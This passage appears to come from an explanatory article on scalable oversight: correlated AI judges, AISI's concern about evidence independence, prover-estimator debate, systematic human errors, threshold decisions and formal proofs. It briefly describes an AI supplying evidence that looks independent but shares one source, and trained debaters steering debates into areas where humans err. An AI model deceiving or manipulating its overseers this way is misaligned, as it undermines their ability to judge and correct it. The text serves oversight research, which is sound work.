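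*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine judges from seven model families, and finds that no weighting of their votes yields a third independent vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong about a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

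The judges' accuracy matters as well as their independence. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, not how often the majority is right. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker ones, the group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models alone.

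### Who checks that evidence is independent?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists "independence of evidence" among the open problems in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda. AISI is concerned that an AI system could make its overseers overconfident by supplying many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. AISI adds that people's biases are strongly correlated between judges and over time, so asking more people may repeat an error instead of averaging it out.

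In the prover-estimator debate protocol, the guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't normally depend on the evidence being independent. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that it does if the debaters use majority votes over evidence to make an argument stable, because a vote over dependent evidence may give a different answer from the original argument. The protocol can't check independence by asking people more questions, since ten pieces of evidence that agree look the same whether each is right for its own reasons or all ten repeat one mistake. To tell these cases apart, a judge needs to know how the evidence came about. AISI asks whether debates could settle that too, but nobody has shown that they can.

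In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the same concern to AI systems that do safety research. Every study could be correct within its stated uncertainty, yet the overall conclusion could be badly overconfident if the studies share a false assumption. They expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research than when humans do, because copies of a model share weights and training data.

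One response is to require arguments that survive some systematic errors. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025), Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all possible questions as unreliable and replace people's answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds after Bob's replacements. It is difficult to decide what ε should be a fraction of, because people might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most of their debates into that 1%. A reader also asked how to measure ε on questions without known answers. One suggestion was to compare people's answers with those of larger expert teams who take more time.

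### When a wrong answer near the threshold matters

Sometimes a gap is unnecessary because mistakes in close cases lose little. Suppose acting on a yes gains 1 if a program accepts on its next run and loses 1 if it rejects, while doing nothing gains 0. Acting is then worth 2p - 1 on average, where p is the acceptance probability. At p = 0.5001, wrongly doing nothing loses 0.0002 on average. At p = 0.6 it loses 0.2, but sampling rarely leads to that mistake.

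With a margin of ε and k samples, a mistake causes a loss of 2ε and has probability at most e^(-2ε²k), so the average loss is at most 2εe^(-2ε²k). This bound is largest when ε is 1/(2√k), where it is about 0.61/√k. So 3,679 samples keep the average loss to at most 0.01 for every value of p, without any promise.

But this depends on the stakes shrinking with the margin. Suppose a regulator must license a product exactly when p is above 1/2, and a wrong decision costs ten million dollars even at p = 0.5001. With a few thousand samples, the regulator would get such a case wrong almost half of the time. To avoid the sharp cutoff, the regulator could charge a licence fee that varies gradually with p, or draw the threshold at random from the interval between 0.4 and 0.6. With a random threshold, raising p by 0.0001 would raise the chance of a licence by only 0.05 percentage points, but each applicant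 would still either get a licence or not, and some would have good reason to object to a lottery.

The rewards in prover-estimator debate are already gradual, because Alice can gain only in proportion to the error in Bob's probability.

Treating the stakes as gradual makes no sense when a tiny margin encodes a definite fact. In the earlier construction "z or φ", the probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when φ has a satisfying assignment. If φ describes the ways a chip could fail, and there is exactly one, the probability may exceed 1/2 by only 2^-101, but missing that failure could still mean recalling every chip.

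### Proof for exact steps, debate for uncertain evidence

A short proof, if somebody can find one, can settle facts like this when sampling can't. For example, suppose the question is whether more than half of all strings of 101 bits contain more ones than zeros. Flipping every bit pairs each string that has more ones with a string that has more zeros, so the fraction is exactly 1/2 and the answer is no. A proof checker such as Lean can verify this argument with certainty, whereas no feasible number of samples could distinguish 1/2 from 1/2 + 2^-101.

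Debaters could therefore give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical subclaims and debate only the uncertain evidence. This would stop a dishonest estimator from defeating a long derivation by doubting each step slightly.

The connection between the two parts is harder to secure. A software company might prove that its program never sends a patient's records without authorisation, but someone must still judge whether the formal definition of "authorisation" matches what the hospital meant. If it doesn't, the proof is about the wrong property. AISI expects most practical arguments to contain at least one such step, where a single mistake invalidates everything that follows. It suggests looking for protocols that rely on accidental mistakes being less damaging than deliberate ones.

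Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree about what counts as a good answer. They point out that work that looks crisp often contains many fuzzy decisions. For example, when one AI system tests another for dangerous behaviour, a computer can check that the test code runs correctly, but somebody still has to decide which behaviours to look for and what the results mean.
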